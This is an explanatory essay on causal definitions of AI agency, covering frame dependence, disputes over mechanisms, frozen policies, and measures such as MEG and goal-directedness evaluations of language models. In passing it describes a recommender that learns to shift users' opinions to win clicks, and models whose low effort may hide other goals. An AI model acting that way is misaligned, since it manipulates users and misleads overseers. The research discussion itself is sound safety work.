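Under the random dictator rule, one citizen chosen at random decides for the whole country, so the country's preferences change with every draw. Some of the error probably comes from the random choice of citizen, which no model could predict. The baseline is also easy to beat because it ignores the interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept.

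### The thermometer and its blueprint

A coarse-grained model can also keep an agent but move the labels. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. Somebody builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. The designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on a different scale, so with all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. Two other modellers each leave out one variable:

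| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | chance | utility |
| Thermometer and reading | – | decision | utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | decision | utility | – |

The thermometer is a chance event, a decision or a utility, depending on the other variables in the model. Kenton and colleagues argue that this isn't a contradiction. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is how a blueprint becomes a thermometer. If the model omits the blueprint, the mechanism is what kind of thermometer gets made, which includes the designer's choice. When a modeller leaves out a decision, the procedure labels the variables that decision directly affects as decisions. When a modeller leaves out a utility, the procedure labels that utility's direct causes as utilities.

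Leaving out a utility variable is the more worrying case for safety. The original recommender was rewarded for real clicks. If the model omits clicks, the user's opinions become a utility, and changing them appears to be the system's goal in itself. In the fuller model, changing opinions was only a means to more clicks, so whether something is a goal or a means also depends on the choice of variables.

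All three thermometer models contain an agent. In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Kenton expected that coarse-graining would generally preserve whether a system contains any agents, though not how many there are or which variables are decisions and utilities, but had no results to support this. "Discovering Agents" is more cautious and says that the choice of coarse-graining may affect whether the procedure discovers agents. It obviously does in extreme cases. For example, a model that includes the mouse's choice and the time of day, but nothing that the choice affects, contains no agent.

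### Agency relative to a frame

Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame, and say that decisions and utilities make sense only relative to one. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They start from an account in philosophy and biology that says an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each of these properties depends on an arbitrary prior choice.

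An agent's boundary can be drawn in different places. In Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, we might count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have that as its goal. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if we look at its outputs, but not if we look at its rule, which never changes.

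Abel and colleagues rely on "Discovering Agents" for their account of the source of action. They claim that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another reveals none. The thermometer example doesn't show this, because every version of it contains an agent. In the mouse example, no agent is found if you leave out everything the mouse's choice affects, but nobody looking for agents would leave all of that out. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof for later.

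Their point about goals has less force against a definition that relies on experiments. They acknowledge that behaviour doesn't determine a system's goal when nobody intervenes, and the 2022 procedure consists of interventions. If someone rewires the heating so that a setting of 20°C makes the room freezing, the broken thermostat will still set the heating to 20°C. Because it doesn't adapt, the procedure gives no reason to assign it a goal.

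Kenton and colleagues set out to replace modellers' unsupported judgements about where the decisions are, but their procedure needs a list of variables, and choosing them also takes judgement. They offer advice, such as including the things one is concerned about and making sure it is clear how to measure and set each variable, but no method for finding the list. The choice can also change a safety conclusion, so a developer who wanted a reassuring answer could look for variables that gave it. For example, the path test shows an incentive to influence the reward in the coarse diagram of the actor-critic system, but it doesn't apply to the detailed diagram.

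However, a result can depend on the choice of variables without being arbitrary. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but anyone who measures in the same frame gets the same answer. Likewise, once the variables are fixed, experiments determine the labels. Christiano's diagram has the same variables as the correct two-agent diagram but labels the action as a chance event, and an experiment proves that label wrong. The coarse diagram, by contrast, has different variables, and under Jørgensen and colleagues' assumptions its predictions agree with those of the detailed one.

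For most purposes, this dependence on the choice of variables seems to be part of the definition rather than a flaw in it. But it means the procedure can't produce a complete list of a system's agents. The comparison with speed is also limited, because physics has a rule for converting a speed from any frame to any other. Causal abstraction can check a simple model against a more detailed one, but the two smaller thermometer models leave out different variables, so neither is a simplified version of the other. To compare them, someone first has to build the model with all three variables.

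## Disputes over frozen policies, mechanisms and degrees of agency

After choosing the variables, a modeller still has to decide which of them are mechanisms. This is easy in the mouse example, because the iciness of the floor clearly governs how the mouse's choice affects its position. Ryan Carey, who had helped develop the path test for incentives, doubted that anyone could make this distinction for a real animal or machine.

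### Which variables are mechanisms?

In a 2022 comment on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Carey wrote that the definition works well once the variables are neatly divided, but that physical systems don't come already divided. Someone has to decide what counts as the system's policy and what the policy responds to. An action's effects come too late to cause it, so the policy can only respond to a representation of those effects, such as an expectation about where the cheese will be. Carey suspected that there are no objectively right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex is a policy, whether an ant fights because something in it represents a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle must be before they count. Carey concluded that there is still no full procedure for identifying agents.

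Tom Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on the division, but pointed to an appendix of the 2022 paper that derives it from a repeated game. The example is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly pulls one of several slot-machine arms and collects the payout. Kenton and colleagues build the graph in four steps:

1. Draw the arm pulled and the payout in each of two rounds, with an arrow from arm to payout.
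2. Give each variable a mechanism. For the payout this is how well each arm pays, and for the arm it is the policy. The policy in round two depends on what happened in round one, so arrows run to it from the first arm and the first payout.
3. Leave the first arm and the first payout out of the graph. The route from the first payout's mechanism, through the payout, to the second policy becomes a direct arrow.
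4. Merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. Measuring the merged policy means measuring it in round two, while setting it means setting it in both rounds.

The remaining graph has an arrow from the arm to the payout, a mechanism for each, and an arrow from the payout's mechanism to the arm's mechanism, which is the policy. Kenton and colleagues mark the second arrow as terminal, so Algorithm 2 labels the arm a decision and the payout a utility.

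Suppose the program pulls arm A first, stays with it if it pays out and otherwise switches to B. If A pays out 80% of the time, the policy in round two is "pull A" with probability 0.8. If someone lowers A's rate to 30% in both rounds, that probability falls to 0.3, because the policy depends on the first round's result. This partly answers Carey's question about representations. Here an action's effects are represented only by a record of what happened last time.

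Strictly, though, this simple program would fail the 2022 test, because its policy responds to payouts that it can't influence, which breaks the second condition for a terminal edge. If both arms pay at the same rate, the choice between them makes no difference, yet the program stays with A 90% of the time when the rate is 90% and only 10% of the time when it is 10%. A program that played long enough to compare the arms, and always broke ties the same way, would pass.

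The construction also needs rounds, and a reflex doesn't obviously have any. Everitt answered that evolution would have given people different reflexes in a different kind of world, so the decision behind a reflex is evolution's. He said the same of the ant. This makes a round something like a generation. His answer is coherent, but it depends on choosing the generation as the round, and a physiologist studying one person's knee would choose differently.

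Roman Leventov also worried that some mechanisms exist only in the modeller's head. If nobody can set a mechanism, or learn about it except by watching the variable it supposedly governs, the modeller can imagine it to be anything. Leventov would treat such mechanisms as beliefs and draw the arrows the other way, from events to beliefs about them. This objection seems wrong for the mouse, because an experimenter can salt the floor and make it less icy whatever anyone believes. It is stronger against the recommender's graph, in which one mechanism is how posts change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues accept the underlying principle, since they extend their advice about measuring and setting variables to mechanisms.

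Leventov also pointed out that people can change their policy in the middle of an interaction, after a single event, and that others can anticipate this. Algorithm 1 can't represent such a change directly, because it stops with an error if it finds an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism variable. A modeller can avoid this by describing the policy more broadly. For example, if a driver plans to take the motorway but leaves it on seeing a traffic jam, the modeller can treat this as one unchanging policy, "take the motorway unless it is jammed". But a broad enough policy can include any amount of learning, and then it never adapts to anything.

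In 2021 Eric Langlois and Everitt modelled learning systems whose actions a human can override, but they misplaced the policy, drawing it as an ordinary decision with an arrow from the override. Kenton and colleagues point out that a reader could take this to mean that the system sees the override before choosing its action. They redrew the arrow to run between mechanisms, so that the policy depends on how overriding works in general, not on what the human does in a particular case.

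Everitt defended the work more broadly as an attempt to clarify concepts. Replying to the question about computational demands, he called the existence of practical causal inference algorithms "almost irrelevant" to its value, and elsewhere he argued that the experiment need only be possible in principle. This fairly answers the objection that the experiments are too demanding to run, but it answers Carey less well, because even a thought experiment requires someone to say what changes and what gets measured, and nobody has settled that for the ant.

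### Thermostats and frozen policies

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count the thermostat as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its creation process as one, because its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the heater. They treat most reinforcement learning systems in the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally does not.

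Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and would find it strange to call a thermostat plus the history of its design an agent. The account can also classify two identical objects differently. A stone that rolled into a pipe and happened to fit involves no agent, but if a plumber picked the stone for its size, the stone and the plumber's choice together involve one.

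Kenton and colleagues admit that this may be inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This seems right for safety purposes. The recommender trained on predicted clicks may be frozen by the time anyone uses it, but it will still promote angry posts because they scored well during training. An analyst who tested only the frozen policy would find no agent and miss the reason for its behaviour.

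It is less clear that the frozen part should never count. A critic on the forum LessWrong applied the definition to three systems whose trained weights stay fixed.

The simplest case is a policy trained in the mouse's three-square grid with the cheese always on the left. It learns to go left, and it still goes left if the cheese is moved to the right. The critic agreed with "Discovering Agents" that this policy is not an agent.

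Another policy had the same training but can see the squares, and has learned to move towards the cheese wherever it is. The critic considered this policy an agent because it changes direction when the cheese moves. The 2022 definition doesn't count it as one, because the policy is the rule "go towards the cheese you see", which stays the same when the cheese moves. The result is the same if the model leaves out what the policy sees. The direction would then respond to the cheese distribution, but it would still respond if an experimenter always carried the mouse to a random square afterwards, just as a steel toy would still veer towards a magnet. If someone reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the mouse right, the mouse would keep walking away from the cheese.

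The critic's hardest case is a language model acting in a simulated world. When someone lowers the gravity, the model detects the change, reasons about it in its context (the text it has read and written so far) and adjusts its movements. The critic said this model was clearly an agent, although its weights are as frozen as those of the other two.

Whether the 2022 definition agrees depends on what the modeller represents as the policy. If the policy is the whole function from context to next action, the weights fix it and gravity can't change it. The model is then following one long rule, like the driver who leaves the motorway when it is jammed. The modeller can instead treat each jump as a round and the policy as the rule the model is currently using to choose its jumps. Gravity affects the outcomes of earlier jumps, which are recorded in the context, and the current rule depends on that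 record. Leaving the earlier jumps out of the graph, as in the bandit construction, produces a direct arrow from gravity to the policy.

The bandit example is a good reason to allow the second drawing. A bandit algorithm's code is also fixed, and only its stored record of payouts changes. If that record is enough to make the bandit's policy a mechanism that adapts, the text in a language model's context should be enough too. Kenton and colleagues' qualifier "in general" allows for this.

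The drawing alone doesn't make the model an agent, because the arrow must also be terminal. One could test this by disconnecting the controls. If the model detected the change and stopped adjusting its jumps to gravity, it had been adjusting them because of their effect on where it landed. If it kept adjusting them, it would be more like the steel toy.

The choice between graphing training and graphing the deployed system matters for the AI agents that companies now deploy, which work through long tasks with fixed weights. Suppose a user asks one to find the cheapest flight, and the airline's website stops working halfway through. A graph of training shows a process that adapts to whatever earned reward. A graph of the deployed system may show an agent that switches to another website to find a low fare. The two graphs can have different utilities, and the training graph alone cannot represent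 a goal that the system picked up from its instructions.

In the exchange with Carey, Everitt described a similar idea, "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably doesn't quite qualify. He called these thoughts half-developed. A language model would meet this standard to the extent that it can adapt without retraining.

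In a 2023 post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues announced a forthcoming result that adaptation requires a causal model. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published the proof in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They consider an agent that learns of each change to its environment before choosing a policy, and measure its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible result. If its regret stays low across a large enough set of changes, it must have learned an approximately correct causal model of the environment. The proof works by changing the environment gradually, noting where the agent switches policy, and inferring the probabilities that would make this the right place to switch.

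*General Agents Contain World Models*, a 2025 follow-up by Richens and colleagues, proves that an agent able to achieve many different multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. The theorems suggest how a frozen system could behave like an agent, since training may already have given it a model that it can use when circumstances change, but they don't decide whether such a system is an agent.

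### How much of an agent?

Algorithm 1 draws an edge whenever two distributions differ at all. A mouse that goes right 51% of the time when the cheese is usually on the right, and 49% of the time when it usually isn't, can get the same terminal edge as a mouse that never makes a mistake. With finitely many trials, an experimenter would also need a threshold for deciding whether the difference was real.

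Matt MacDermott, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, three of the six people who wrote the 2022 paper, soon described agency as a matter of degree. "Adaptation comes in degrees", wrote MacDermott and colleagues in 2023. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. The group proposed measuring how quickly a system adapts, by changing mechanisms over different timescales, and how effectively it adapts, by comparing its performance with and without the change. One could also record which changes of environment and goal the system copes with.

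They adopted Dennett's ranking of agents by how they adapt, which runs from evolution through experience and planning to learning from others. They thought language models probably belong at the highest level, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt. This counts adaptation within the context, which the 2022 paper had not discussed.

Describing the timescales on which systems adapt also makes the argument about frozen policies somewhat less contentious, because one can do so without deciding which kind of adaptation makes something a real agent. A reflex adapts over evolutionary time, a thermostat when engineers redesign it, and a language model both in training and, much faster, within a conversation.

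In a 2023 post, MacDermott and colleagues describe eight dimensions of agency, including speed, effectiveness, the number of options a system has, its influence, how coherently it pursues a long-term goal and whether it preserves itself. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but the dimensions don't produce a single ranking. AlphaGo, the Go program, is more coherent than a person but has far fewer options, so which is more of an agent depends on how one weighs coherence against options.

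In 2024 MacDermott and colleagues produced an actual number for one part of this, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. To allow for agents that are not very good at getting what they want, the method considers every level of success that is possible. For each level, it takes the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. The score comes from whichever of these policies, π′, best predicts the real behaviour:

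MEG = max over π′ of E[ ln π′(action | what the system observes) − ln(1/*n*) ]

Here *n* is the number of options, and the average is over what the system really does. For several decisions, one adds up the terms.

The example is a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes to it 80% of the time. The best predictor is a policy that also goes to the cheese 80% of the time:

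0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A coin toss scores ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that ignores the cheese and moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because knowing the goal makes its behaviour just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such scores a minus sign.

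One test of the measure used a grid of four rows and ten columns, where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The score fell towards zero as the agent's policy became more random. Another test enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and used the best policy each time. The score for the true goal fell, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. But when the method searched for whatever goal fitted best, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if those were its only goal.

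MEG partly avoids Carey's problem because nobody has to label the mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues list that labelling, and the yes-or-no verdict, as limitations of the 2022 approach. The modeller still has to choose the variables, and some choices make the score uninformative. For example, any deterministic policy can get the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the actions it produces, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little.

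A drawback of MEG is that it measures behaviour only in the situations that actually arise. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always goes left gets it every time and scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that looks for the cheese. Moving the cheese would immediately distinguish the two policies, but MEG doesn't include that experiment. Kenton and colleagues had made much the same complaint about Orseau and colleagues' method.

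MEG can also confuse goals with means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, and nothing else connects the decision to the outcome, MEG will rate the system as at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the outcome. The mouse on the ice can't see the cheese, and its choice affects whether it gets the cheese only through its position. By this measure, it wants to be on the right-hand square at least as much as it wants the cheese. The cheese lottery in the 2022 procedure distinguishes these two goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions of this kind might help separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave the idea for later work.

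Measuring goal-directedness in language models required another approach. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues measured how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. The tasks involved gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. The researchers used each model's results on simpler subtasks to estimate how well it would do on the full task if it used its abilities fully. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of that estimate. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference.

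This separates effort from ability, which a plain test score can't do. But a model with a low score may still have goals, because a model pursuing something other than its assigned task would also appear not to be trying. Finding out what such a model was pursuing would take a different experiment.
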